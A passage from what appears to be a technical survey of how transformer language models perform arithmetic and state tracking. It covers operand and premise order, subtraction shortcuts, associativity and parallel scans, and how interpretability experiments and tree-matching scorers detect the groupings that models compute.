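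Larger models also violate commutativity. In *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) count over 1,700 violations of A + B = B + A in tests of language models. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) had Google's Gemma-2-2b add numbers of one to eight digits, ranked the model's 79,000 internal connections by how much each mattered for the answer, and compared the rankings across types of problem. The model relied on noticeably different connections when the longer number came first than when it came second, and accuracy differed by more than 20% in some cases.

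Sun concludes that the model doesn't respect commutativity. His evidence is a little weaker than this conclusion, because he sampled the two types of problem separately instead of swapping the same pairs of numbers. Two different sets of connections could also produce the same partial results. Either way, the equivalence class describes the task, and a model may be better at one member of the class than at another. A structural scorer should accept both orders, with differences in accuracy measured separately.

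### Operand order and premise order

Operand order is the left-to-right order of the two branches below a node, while premise order is the order in which the prompt presents the facts. In the prompt "b = a + 3, a = 2", moving "a = 2" to the front changes the premise order, but the tree is still an addition with the leaves 2 and 3.

Premise order affects where a transformer can compute a result, even when the operation commutes. Causal masking lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. If "a = 2" comes first, the vectors at "b = a + 3" can already contain the value 5. If "a = 2" comes second, the model computes those vectors without access to the 2 and can't revise them afterwards, so it has to compute b at a later position. The partial result is the same in both orders, but a probe trained to find it at one position may miss it at another.

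Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured how much this restriction lowers accuracy on multiple-choice reading comprehension. They gave 21 language models a passage either before or after the question and its four options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last, which was almost as low as with no passage. When the passage comes last, the model encodes the options before it reaches the passage. Its final position can attend to everything, but the option vectors contain no information about the passage.

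Two interventions support this explanation. In the better order, accuracy fell to 42.5% when Ok and Lee blocked attention from the options to the passage. In the worse order, it rose to 62.8% when they repeated the options after the passage. Models without a causal mask, such as BERT, showed almost no gap between the two orders, but they also differ in size and training, so the interventions are better evidence.

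Reasoning problems show a similar effect. According to *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), models do best when the premises follow the order of the solution, and accuracy can drop by over 30% when they don't. The effect is much weaker once the reasoning is written out. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), OLMo-3.1-32B still reached 78% accuracy when extracting answers from written reasoning with its lines shuffled. Written reasoning already contains the partial results, which presumably leaves the model much less to compute.

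A study's results can still depend on premise order even if its scorer ignores operand order. Researchers have to vary the order of the premises in the prompt to find out whether a model builds the same tree each time.

### Subtraction and adding a negative

Swapping the operands of a subtraction reverses the sign of the result, so a minus node doesn't count towards $k$, and the class of a − b contains only one tree.

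We can rewrite a − b as a + (−b). Addition is commutative, so (−b) + a is in the same class as a + (−b). The minus sign has to move with b, so b + (−a) is not in that class. The rewritten tree also has an extra partial result, −b, unless the scorer treats −b as a leaf. Commutativity alone doesn't make a − b equivalent to a + (−b), so a scorer needs a separate rule to count them as the same.

In an expression that mixes the two operations, the choice of notation changes the size of the class:

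| Tree | Commutative nodes | Trees in its class (distinct leaves) |
|---|---|---|
| a − b | 0 | 1 |
| a + (−b) | 1 | 2 |
| (a+b) − (c+d) | 2 | 4 |
| (a+b) + (−(c+d)) | 3 | 8 |

In (a+b) − (c+d), a model can swap a with b, or c with d, but not (a+b) with (c+d). If it rewrites the subtraction as addition, (a+b) + (−(c+d)), it can also swap the two halves, as long as the minus sign stays with (c+d).

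In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight pretrained models and found that they often drop the minus sign when the result is negative. OLMo-2-32B answered 14% of these problems correctly, or 97% if we ignore the sign. A model that drops the sign answers 5 to both 7 − 2 and 2 − 7, as if subtraction were commutative, but it doesn't necessarily confuse the two orders.

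Yet in the three models that Jobanputra and colleagues examined, a linear probe predicted from the hidden states whether the result should be negative, with at least 99% accuracy. The models failed in the same way on −b + a, so the difficulty seems to be writing a negative answer, not the order of the operands. Instruction-tuned versions of the eight models, which were trained further to follow requests, got 88–100% right.

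### Stepwise calculation in a small transformer

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) show how commutativity can help a model get the right answer by a method that fails on other problems. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions. In a typical problem, a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b, and the model has to give c without writing any steps. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts, and every number fits in one token.

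Each step after the first combines the previous variable with a new number. Addition and subtraction are equally likely, and so are the two operand orders, so the variable comes after the minus sign in a quarter of these steps, as in b = 3 − a. The training problems had one to five steps, with 25,000 different calculations for each length above one. To stop the model from relying on memorized partial results, Lin and colleagues removed test problems whose opening calculations overlapped with the training set.

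When every training problem listed its steps in the order of calculation, the model got 100% on new problems of up to five steps, 99% on six steps and nearly 90% on seven. Lin and colleagues then used activation patching, a form of interchange intervention, to see how it did this. They ran the model on two problems that differed slightly, copied part of the internal state from one run into the other, and measured the effect on the correct answer $r$:

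$$PE=\frac{\text{logit}_{\text{clean}}(r)-\text{logit}_{\text{patched}}(r)}{\text{logit}_{\text{clean}}(r)}$$

A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. A large patching effect, $PE$, means the copied part matters for the answer.

The effects were concentrated at the end of each step and moved to later steps in deeper layers. We'd expect this pattern if the model finishes one step and passes its result to the next. But it could also be passing on the original numbers, so Lin and colleagues changed the numbers in the first two steps while keeping the second result fixed. For example, they replaced a = 4 + 6 and d = a + 5 with a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10, which leaves d at 15. The patching effect then faded from the third step on, but it remained strong when d changed too.

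They also limited how far back each token could attend. Each step takes six tokens. The model failed completely with a window of six tokens, but its accuracy recovered rapidly once the window included the previous step's result. Together, these experiments are good evidence that the model computes and reuses the partial results in the reference tree.

### The collapse when premises are shuffled

Lin and colleagues trained the same architecture again on problems with their steps shuffled, using up to five orders for each calculation. This model did much worse, even on test problems in the original order:

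| Premise order in the test | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 100% | 87% | 57% | 43% | 23% |
| Reverse | 100% | 81% | 51% | 38% | 19% |
| Random | 100% | 83% | 53% | 37% | 23% |

The order in the test made little difference. What mattered far more was how many steps subtracted a variable. These are the results for problems in forward order:

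| Problem length | No variable subtracted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
| 4 steps | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
| 5 steps | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Random guessing among 23 answers would be right about 4% of the time, so the model did no better than chance on five-step problems with two or more subtracted variables. Its 43% accuracy on five-step problems overall is also misleading, because about 32% of them subtract no variable ($0.75^4$), and these account for most of its correct answers.

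Lin and colleagues call this failure the "Variable as Subtrahend Plight" (the subtrahend is the number being subtracted). They think the model learned to chain the numbers together and skip the variables. In the example above, it can get c from 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9 without working out a or b. This works whenever no variable follows a minus sign, because each number then keeps its own sign in the final total. If b is 3 − a instead, the minus sign applies to all of a, and c becomes 4 + 3 − 6 − 2. The step in which the 6 and the 2 appear no longer shows their signs in the total.

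The model trained on a fixed order lost little accuracy as the number of subtracted variables rose, even on seven-step problems. The architecture can therefore handle such steps, and subtraction alone doesn't explain the collapse.

There is also some direct evidence for the shortcut. Lin and colleagues patched a larger, pretrained GPT-2 that they had trained further on shuffled problems. When a step had the form "number + variable", "variable + number" or "variable − number", only the positions of the numbers and the output affected the answer. When it had the form "number − variable", the variable's position also mattered. This fits the explanation, though this model is more accurate than the one in the tables.

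Pan and colleagues describe the finding differently in their survey. They write that the shortcut works for fixed templates and that performance collapses when the premises are shuffled. But Lin and colleagues found stepwise calculation in the model trained on a fixed order, and the number-chaining shortcut in the model trained on shuffled premises. (Lin and colleagues may have caused some of the confusion, since they also call reliance on a fixed order a shortcut.)

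### How general is the failure?

Better training makes the failure much less severe. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the shuffled problems, and it solved 61% of the five-step problems in random order when all four variables were subtracted. The pretrained GPT-2 solved 44% of such problems, and 81% of those with three subtracted variables, after they increased the five-step calculations in its training data to 500,000.

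Lin and colleagues still see a core reasoning flaw that more data doesn't fix, which seems too strong given how far these scores are above chance. Only about one in 256 of the five-step training problems subtracts a variable at all four opportunities, so the remaining errors may partly reflect a lack of practice. However, rarity doesn't explain the original model's errors well. That model failed on most five-step problems with just one subtracted variable, even though about 42% of its five-step training problems were of this kind.

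Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on three-step problems, without letting them write out their reasoning. They kept every partial result between 0 and 22, so negative numbers couldn't cause the errors. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variable to about 30% with two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variable than on three-step problems with two. The results were similar when the problems were about numbers of apples. In forward order, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 98%, 79% and 35% with zero, one and two subtracted variables.

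The large models' results are strikingly similar to the small model's, but these tests examined only the models' answers. The large models might chain numbers, or they might track variables but be bad at subtracting them. All four large models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have directly replicated the experiment on newer ones, so it provides little evidence of what current systems can do.

### What this means for a lenient scorer

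Suppose a study recovers the calculation 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 from a model and compares it with the reference tree for c = 4 + b. The running totals, from left to right, are 8, 5 and 9, which are the values of a, b and c. The only difference from the reference is that the last step is b + 4 instead of 4 + b. A scorer that allows swaps will give full marks, which is right if the goal is to check whether the model did this calculation correctly. But the match doesn't show that the model worked out what each variable stands for, which it would need to do if b were 3 − a.

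With the premises reversed, the chain might be 4 − 3 + 6 + 2, with running totals of 1, 7 and 9. The values of a and b no longer appear, and swaps alone can't turn this tree into the reference. A scorer that rewrites the subtraction as adding a negative and also allows regrouping would still accept it.

A stricter scorer wouldn't solve the problem, because it would also reject a model that tracks every variable and happens to compute b + 4. Including problems with subtracted variables and reporting their scores separately would be better. A model that calculates step by step should do about as well on these as on the others, while one that chains the numbers should do much worse.

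## Associativity: regrouping steps and changing the partial results

An operation $*$ is associative if regrouping never changes the result, meaning that $(x*y)*z = x*(y*z)$ for every $x$, $y$ and $z$. Addition and multiplication are associative, but subtraction isn't, because (7 − 2) − 1 is 4 while 7 − (2 − 1) is 6.

An operation can be associative without being commutative, or commutative without being associative. Joining pieces of text is associative, but swapping the pieces changes the result. Averaging two numbers is commutative but not associative. Averaging 2 and 4 and then averaging the result with 8 gives 5.5, but averaging 4 and 8 first and then averaging the result with 2 gives 4. A scorer therefore has to check the two laws separately for each operation.

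### Counting the groupings

Let $G(n)$ be the number of ways to group $n$ terms without changing their order. The last step always joins a block of the first $k$ terms to a block of the remaining $n-k$, and each block has its own groupings, so

$$G(n)=\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}G(k)\,G(n-k)=\frac{1}{n}\binom{2n-2}{n-1},\qquad G(1)=1$$

The number of ways to group the terms of a sum two at a time, without reordering them, is a Catalan number. Starting from one term, the sequence is 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and so on. The five groupings of four terms are ((a+b)+c)+d, (a+(b+c))+d, (a+b)+(c+d), a+((b+c)+d) and a+(b+(c+d)).

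In a sum, a model can also start with terms that aren't neighbours, such as a and c. Four distinct terms have 24 orders with five groupings each, which makes 120 ordered trees. Each tree has three plus signs, and swapping the operands at any of them gives eight versions of the same grouping. That leaves 120/8 = 15 groupings that differ in more than operand order. Twelve of them add one number at a time, and the other three add two pairs and then combine the results.

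Two trees are AC-equivalent if we can turn one into the other by swapping the operands of commutative operations and regrouping associative ones. All 120 trees for a four-term sum are AC-equivalent. The number of such trees grows quickly:

| Distinct terms in the sum | Groupings in a fixed order | Groupings when swaps don't count | Ordered trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 120 |
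| 5 | 14 | 105 | 1,680 |
| 8 | 429 | 135,135 | 17,297,280 |

### Why experiments can detect regrouping

Unlike a swap, regrouping changes some of the partial results. With four terms, there are ten possible sums of two or three numbers, and each tree produces two of them on the way to the total. These two sums determine the tree except for operand order, so an experiment that detected every partial result could tell all 15 groupings apart. The numbers have to vary, because in a case like 3 + 4 + 3, the first pair and the last pair both add up to 7.

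*Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) describes an early test of this kind, on networks that read bracketed sums and differences one symbol at a time. For 9 − (2 + 3), a recursive strategy first adds 2 and 3 to get 5, then subtracts 5 from 9. A cumulative strategy subtracts 2 and then 3, with running totals of 7 and 4. Probes predicted the cumulative values more accurately than the recursive ones, which makes a fully recursive strategy unlikely.

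Unlike a probe, an interchange intervention can test whether a network uses a partial result. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explained the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with an imaginary network that adds three numbers. They wrote their hypothesis as a causal model, a small program whose variables the experimenter can set by hand. The program computes x + y, stores the result, and then adds z. To test the hypothesis, we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the state at the suspected location with its state from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the network uses that location to store x + y, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

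This pair of inputs can't distinguish the groupings, because each number rises by 3 and all three groupings predict the same output. If the location holds y + z, the output should be 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12, and if it holds x + z, the output should be 2 + 4 + 6, which is 12 again. The predictions all differ only when the three numbers change by different amounts. With (4, 9, 5) as the second input, they are 16 for x + y, 15 for y + z and 11 for x + z. Geiger and colleagues' method can still tell the groupings apart because it requires agreement on every pair of inputs, not only the pair in their example.

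### Adding three numbers in GPT-2

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran this experiment on a real model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to solve X + Y + Z for numbers from 1 to 10, and it learned to do this perfectly. Only 1,000 such problems exist, and the fine-tuning set had 2,560 examples, so the model had probably seen most of the problems and may have memorized some of the sums.

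They compared seven causal models, each with one intermediate variable P:

- P is X, Y or Z alone, so the model hasn't added anything yet.
- P is X+Y, Y+Z or X+Z, so the model has added one pair and still has to add the remaining number.
- P is X+Y+Z, so the model has finished.

A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so swapping individual neurons could miss it. Pîslar and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search, a method from 2023 that looks for a set of directions in the network's internal state. Let $h_b$ be the state on the original problem and $h_s$ the state on a second problem. The swap replaces $h_b$ with

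$$h'=h_b+R^{\top}(R\,h_s-R\,h_b)$$

where $R$ has $k$ rows, all perpendicular and of length 1. The new state matches the second problem along these $k$ directions and the original problem along all others. The method starts with an arbitrary $R$ and adjusts it by gradient descent until the network's answers after the swap match the causal model's predictions as closely as possible.

Pîslar and colleagues ran a separate search for each causal model and each of GPT-2's 12 layers, with 256,000 training examples per search. The state covered all six tokens of the prompt, or 4,608 numbers. They tried $k$ = 64, 128 and 256, with similar results. They scored each search by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts. If the original problem is 4 + 2 + 8 and the second is 3 + 9 + 7, P changes from 6 to 12 under the X+Y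 model, so the answer should change from 14 to 20. The Y+Z model also predicts 20 here, but across random pairs of problems the two models agree only about 7% of the time.

Up to layer 4, the searches could locate X, Y and Z separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the total, X+Y+Z. In between, accuracy changed gradually, and the models for X+Y and for Z were more accurate than those for X, Y, X+Z and Y+Z, though none of them was fully accurate. The X+Y+Z model was perfectly accurate in every layer.

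That last result shows that a high score for a sum doesn't mean the network has added anything. In the first layers, the total scores perfectly even though the numbers are still separate. If the chosen directions carry X, Y and Z side by side, swapping all three changes the answer exactly as swapping their total would. Directions that carry X and Y separately pass the test for X+Y for the same reason. The better evidence for addition is that in the middle layers X+Y and Z are easier to swap than X or Y alone. We'd expect this if the network has partly combined X and Y but not yet added Z.

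Merin's *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) measured how misleading such copies can be. Qwen2.5-7B solved pairs of short equations, writing first b and then a value that depends on b. When Merin swapped the directions associated with b before the model wrote it, the model wrote the other problem's b in 30% of cases. Removing the overlap with directions that carry a copied input digit reduced this to 2%. Pîslar and colleagues didn't make this correction, so their accuracies for pair sums may partly reflect copies of the two numbers.

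### Why X+Y has the advantage

Pîslar and colleagues think causal attention probably explains the advantage of X+Y. When GPT-2 processes Y, it can attend to X but not to Z, which comes later, so X+Y is the only pair it can add at that point.

This explanation is plausible, but the search covered all six positions at once, so it doesn't show where X+Y forms. It could form at Y, as the explanation suggests, or at the end of the prompt, where all three numbers are available. Searching only the positions before Z would test the explanation more directly.

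In a larger model with the same restriction on attention, the early sum isn't necessary. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (*All for One*, 2025) studied Llama-3-8B on sums A + B + C with numbers up to 100. For the first 15 of its 32 layers, they replaced the state at each position with an average over problems that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. This erased any A + B the model might have stored at B. They then let the last position read from the others for two layers, after which it had to finish the computation without reading from them. The modified model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model solved.

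The attention heads that mattered most carried the three numbers to the last position separately. So if Llama-3-8B adds a pair first, it can do so at the last position, where causal attention doesn't favour X+Y. But the same reduced model failed almost completely on word problems and Python code, so this result may hold only for bare arithmetic.

### Different groupings for different problems

Pîslar and colleagues interpret the gradual transition in the middle layers as a sign that GPT-2 represents different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combined causal models. For example, a combined model might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and all three at once when X is larger.

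In the experiment, an algorithm chose the division. For each causal model, it tested swaps between all 1,000 problems and collected as large a group as it could while keeping accuracy within the group above a threshold. It repeated this with the remaining problems and the other causal models. Any problems left at the end went to the X+Y+Z model, which doesn't specify any intermediate steps. Pîslar and colleagues define a combination's strength as the share of problems it explains without this fallback.

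At layer 7, with thresholds of 90% to 100%, combinations explained more problems than single causal models, and the combination of all the models explained the most. At 80%, the advantage disappeared. A second task, with 64 logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", gave similar results at layer 10. When perfect accuracy was required, one combination covered 75% of the expressions, compared with at most 50% for either of its parts. Another covered 88%, compared with less than 50%.

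This is weak evidence that GPT-2 switches between groupings. Adding candidate models gives the algorithm more ways to cover the same problems, and the algorithm chooses the groups of problems using the same swaps that determine the final score. It also produces a list of problems for each model, but no rule for why the network would add X and Y first on some problems and not others. The middle layers might instead be partway through the addition on every problem. If the network does switch, a scorer would need a separate recovered tree for each problem, because a single tree for the whole task would be wrong for many of them.

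### Expressions with only one correct grouping

When an expression mixes addition with multiplication, associativity no longer applies. To evaluate 2 + 3 × 3 correctly, a model has to multiply first, which gives a partial result of 9 and a final answer of 11. If it adds first, it gets 5 and then 15. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) looked for these partial results in LLaMA 3.2-3B. They wrote 8,547 expressions with three numbers from 1 to 9 and two operators, with and without brackets, and kept the 4,401 that the model answered correctly.

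They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at each layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. The correct partial result appeared in 2,799 of the 4,401 expressions (63.6%), always between layers 16 and 27. It's unclear how strict the criterion was, because in the methods section a value counts as appearing if it is among the ten highest-scoring tokens, while the results section describes it as the top token.

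The 63.6% figure lacks a comparison with how often the wrong grouping's partial result appears. If 5 appeared nearly as often as 9 for 2 + 3 × 3, the figure would mean little, since small numbers are likely to score well anyway in a prompt full of small numbers. A missing value also doesn't prove that the model skipped the step, because the logit lens may not detect information that isn't in the form of an output token.

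Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also trained a linear probe, which predicted the partial results well from the model's internal vectors just after the first layer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if the model has done no arithmetic, a probe that can read two digits can predict their sum perfectly and, for random digits from 1 to 9, account for 88% of the variation in their product. Their most direct evidence about grouping is that exchanging parts of the internal vectors for the two operators pushed the model towards the answer for the wrong grouping in a few examples, including 2 + 3 × 3.

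Probe results are also ambiguous once the model has the answer. In x + y + z, the partial result x + y equals the total minus z. If a state contains the total and z, a probe can read x + y from it even if the model never added x and y first.

Merin ran into this problem with Ouro-1.4B, a model that passes its input through the same layers up to four times. He used word problems with the answer a + b − c, such as one where a girl has 30 stickers, receives 30 more and uses 13. Just before the model wrote the last digit of the answer, a probe could read the last digit of a + b better than copies of the inputs would allow. When Merin changed "gave her" to "took" in the first step, the signal shifted towards a − b, as it should if it reflects that step. But it made up under 1% of the variation left after he removed the inputs and the answer, and he notes that the answer with c added back would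 look exactly the same.

Swapping the directions for a + b changed Ouro's written digit in about 4% of cases. The rate was 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the directions that carry the answer. Merin considers it unresolved whether the model uses a + b.

### Adding everything in one step

A network may also add several numbers without grouping them in pairs. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives an exact recipe for a network with one hidden layer that adds $S$ numbers modulo a prime. Each hidden neuron turns every number into a wave of one frequency, adds the waves and raises the sum to the power $S$. Expanding this power gives many terms, one of which depends only on the total of the $S$ numbers. The other terms nearly cancel when the network averages over enough neurons. Both the number of these other terms and the number of neurons needed grow exponentially with $S$.

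Trained networks can learn something similar. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) describes a network with 2,944 hidden neurons trained to add four numbers modulo 47. Each neuron also settled on a single frequency. The network has only one hidden layer, so it can't compute a + b and then use the result in a later step.

The right tree for such a network has one plus sign with four children. It has no partial results before the total, and it isn't among the 120 trees in the table, because those all combine two things at a time. Under the ordered edit distance, it is two edits from ((a+b)+c)+d. A researcher therefore has to decide before scoring whether the equivalence class should include this flat tree. Interchange interventions don't easily settle whether a network adds everything at once. In the GPT-2 experiment, the causal model for one-step addition was also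 the fallback for problems that no other model explained, so its perfect accuracy isn't evidence for one-step addition.

Large language models might do something comparable on easy problems. Merin had Qwen2.5-7B directly answer two-step problems in which one equation gives b and the answer is k + b or k − b. He replaced the model's state in every layer at the five positions between the equation for b and the position that produces the answer. If those positions carried b forward, the answer should have changed accordingly, but it did in only 0.2–0.3% of cases. When he instead replaced the token of an original number, the answer changed as expected in 88–90% of cases.

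The model seems to read the original numbers late and combine them where it produces the answer. Merin's experiment can't show whether the model still computes b there as a separate step or has memorized the answer for each combination of three numbers. Memorization is feasible because the numbers were all single digits.

### Arithmetic in which regrouping changes the answer

Addition is associative for exact numbers but not always for the numbers a computer stores. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000 + 4 + 4. Working from the left, it gets 1004, rounds to 1000, adds 4 and rounds to 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1008 and rounds to 1010. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps more digits but has the same problem.

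A limited range can have a larger effect. If a system caps every result at 127, then (100 + 50) − 60 becomes 127 − 60, or 67, whereas 100 + (50 − 60) is 90. Addition that wraps around is still associative, including the addition modulo 23 that Lin and colleagues used for their chains.

*Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) raises this issue for computer programs. Recognising that two programs differ only in how they group operations requires knowing which operations are associative for the data type, and this is hard to determine automatically. For school word problems, we can assume exact arithmetic and allow regrouping. For programming problems, whether to allow regrouping depends on how the program stores its numbers, so the scorer's rule should specify the number type as well as the operation.

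Two trees can give the same answer on one problem and still be different calculations, so comparing their answers isn't enough. For example, (a − b) − c and a − (b − c) are equal only when c is 0.

### Combining two rules before applying them

The two proofs that Erin is white in Hou and colleagues' appendix look like two groupings of the same three items. These are the fact that Erin is cold ($x$), the rule that cold people are rough ($f$) and the rule that rough people are white ($g$). One proof computes $g(f(x))$. The other first combines the rules into $g\circ f$ and then applies the combined rule to $x$.

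The conclusions agree because $(g\circ f)(x)=g(f(x))$. This equation defines function composition and is not the associative law, which concerns repeated use of one operation. Here, one tree applies $f$ and then $g$, while the other composes the two rules and then applies the result. Composition is also associative, since $(h\circ g)\circ f=h\circ(g\circ f)$, but that law involves three rules.

A scorer can still count the proofs as the same if it treats a fact as a rule with no conditions. Applying a rule to a fact is then another composition, so the two proofs are true regroupings. This convention is reasonable, but the scorer has to adopt it explicitly. It also has to keep the rules in order, because composition isn't commutative. A fact followed by a chain of three rules therefore has 5 groupings, rather than the 15 it would have if order didn't matter.

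An interchange intervention could show which of the two proofs a model uses. It would run the model on a second problem, in which the last rule makes rough people green instead of white, and copy the state that holds the partial result into the original run. If the model combines the rules first, its answer should change from white to green. If it first concludes that Erin is rough, the partial result is the same in both problems and the answer should stay white, provided the copied state doesn't also contain the last rule.

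## Balanced and sequential groupings inside fixed-depth transformers

The fixed number of layers in a transformer limits the groupings it can carry out. If a model combines T items from left to right, each of the T − 1 steps needs the result of the previous one, so the steps must happen in sequence. A balanced tree also takes T − 1 combinations, but the model can join all the neighbouring pairs at once, then all the pairs of pairs, and so on. Each round halves the number of blocks, so about log₂ T rounds are enough. For 100 items, that means 7 rounds instead of 99 sequential steps. No method that joins two blocks at a time can be faster, because the longest block can at most double in length per round.

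All positions in a layer compute at the same time, and a result formed at one position can reach another only in a later layer. A model that does one round of combining per layer therefore needs as many layers as the tree has levels. With 12 layers, it can combine 100 items in a balanced tree but not from left to right. A layer could also combine several items at once by looking up their result in a stored table, but the table grows exponentially with the length of the run. With six possible items, a table for runs of ten would need about 60 million entries.

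A transformer can use either grouping when the sequence is short. Lin and colleagues' GPT-2 computed five-step calculations from left to right, which fit easily within its 12 layers. The balanced grouping has a clear advantage only when the sequence is long compared with the number of layers.

### Combining moves before knowing the arrangement

Most of the research on this question uses tasks like the shell game, in which someone shuffles cups and the player must say where each one ends up. Each move is a permutation, a rule for reordering a fixed set of objects. Combining permutations is associative but not commutative, so a model can regroup the moves but can't change their order. Eight moves can be grouped in 429 ways.

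In the sequential grouping, every partial result covers all the moves so far, so it gives the cups' current positions. In the balanced grouping, the model also has to combine later moves before it has computed where the cups are. Suppose move 5 swaps the cups in places 1 and 2, and move 6 swaps the cups in places 2 and 3. Together, they send the cup in place 1 to place 3, the cup in place 2 to place 1, and the cup in place 3 to place 2. This holds for any arrangement of the cups, just as "if someone is cold then they are white" holds for anyone, not only Erin.

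Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, apply the idea to any system with a finite set of states $Q$ in which the next state depends only on the current state and the next input:

$$q_t=\delta(q_{t-1},\sigma_t)$$

$q_t$ is the state after input $\sigma_t$. Each input defines a function from old states to new ones, and a network can store this function as a list. With three states, the list [1 1 2] means that states 1 and 2 both lead to state 1, and state 3 leads to state 2. If the next input has the list [2 3 1], looking up each entry of the first list in the second gives [2 2 3], the combined effect of both inputs. Function composition is associative, so the network can combine the lists in any grouping.

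### The parallel scan on eight items

Liu and colleagues build a transformer that does this with a parallel scan, a standard method from parallel computing. At layer $l$, one of two attention heads reads the list at the current position, and the other reads the list $2^{l-1}$ places back. The layer's feedforward part, which works on each position separately, then composes the two lists. If $2^{l-1}$ places back is before the start of the sequence, the second head reads padding that stands for the starting state.

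With eight items, the scan takes three layers. In the table, "3–6" means the combined effect of items 3 to 6, and the padding is left out.

| Position | Input | After layer 1 (looks 1 back) | After layer 2 (looks 2 back) | After layer 3 (looks 4 back) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4–5 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
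| 6 | 6 | 5–6 | 3–6 | 1–6 |
| 7 | 7 | 6–7 | 4–7 | 1–7 |
| 8 | 8 | 7–8 | 5–8 | 1–8 |

After the last layer, every position holds the combined effect of everything up to that point. The scan composes two lists 17 times in total, while a left-to-right calculation does so 7 times, so the scan uses fewer layers but does more work in each.

The whole scan is a graph rather than a tree, because several later steps can use the same partial result. For example, position 4 uses the block 1–2 in layer 2, and position 6 uses it in layer 3. But the steps leading to position 8's final result form the balanced tree, which contains 7 of the 17 compositions. Its last step joins 1–4 to 5–8, where 1–4 comes from 1–2 and 3–4, and 5–8 comes from 5–6 and 7–8.

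Position 7 has a different tree. Its last step joins 1–3 to 4–7, and the smaller blocks are 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7. None of these blocks appears in the tree for position 8. In a left-to-right calculation, the tree for position 7 is the tree for position 8 without its last step. A study that recovers a tree from a scanning model therefore has to specify which position's answer the tree explains.

The grouping also depends on the type of scan. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix-Scannable Models* (Yau, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses the Blelloch scan, which combines blocks up a balanced tree and then passes results back down to fill in the missing totals. For the first seven items, it joins 1–4 to 5–6 and then adds item 7. Apart from the whole sequence, this grouping shares no block with the table's grouping for position 7, even though both scans are correct and have logarithmic depth.

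Yau and colleagues also build models that combine blocks with an operation that isn't associative, such as attention. The scan fixes one grouping, and calculating from left to right could give a different result. So a scorer shouldn't allow regrouping for such a model, although the researchers already know the tree from the model's design.

### How a correct scan scores against a sequential reference

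Suppose the reference tree for eight items is sequential and a model uses the scan. Its balanced tree gets the bracket F1 of 43% given earlier, but this includes the root, which covers all the items in any tree. Without the root, each tree has six brackets and they share two, 1–2 and 1–4, so the model scores 33% even though it is correct.

The balanced and sequential trees share a smaller fraction of their brackets as the sequence gets longer. If T is a power of two, they share only the brackets that start at item 1 and have length 2, 4, 8 and so on up to T/2. With 64 items, that's 5 of 62 brackets, or 8%. A scorer with a sequential reference would therefore give correct models their lowest scores on long problems, where a sequential calculation is least likely to fit into the layers.

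### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Some problems have a shallower solution than the balanced tree. To tell whether a light that was initially off is on after many switch presses, a model only needs to know whether the number of presses is odd. In Liu and colleagues' construction, a single layer does this for a sequence of any given length. Attention counts the presses across all positions at once, so the corresponding tree is flat, and the feedforward part converts the count to odd or even.

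The permutations of three objects, a group known as $S_3$, have a similar shortcut. We can write each one as a rotation by $k$ places (0, 1 or 2), combined with either a fixed swap ($e=1$) or no swap ($e=0$). Moving a rotation past the swap reverses its direction, so the total rotation after a sequence of permutations is

$$k_1+(-1)^{e_1}k_2+(-1)^{e_1+e_2}k_3+\dots \pmod 3$$

A network can first work out whether the number of swaps before each position is odd or even, and then add up the rotations with the right signs. Both steps are counts over the whole sequence, so the number of layers doesn't depend on the sequence's length. Feeding one component's results into the next also works more generally. A proof in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses a separate block of layers for each component, so the total depth is the sum of the components'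 depths.

Liu and colleagues prove that such shortcuts exist whenever the system is solvable. For a group, this means that there is a chain of subgroups from the identity up to the whole group,

$$1=G_0<G_1<\dots<G_k=G$$

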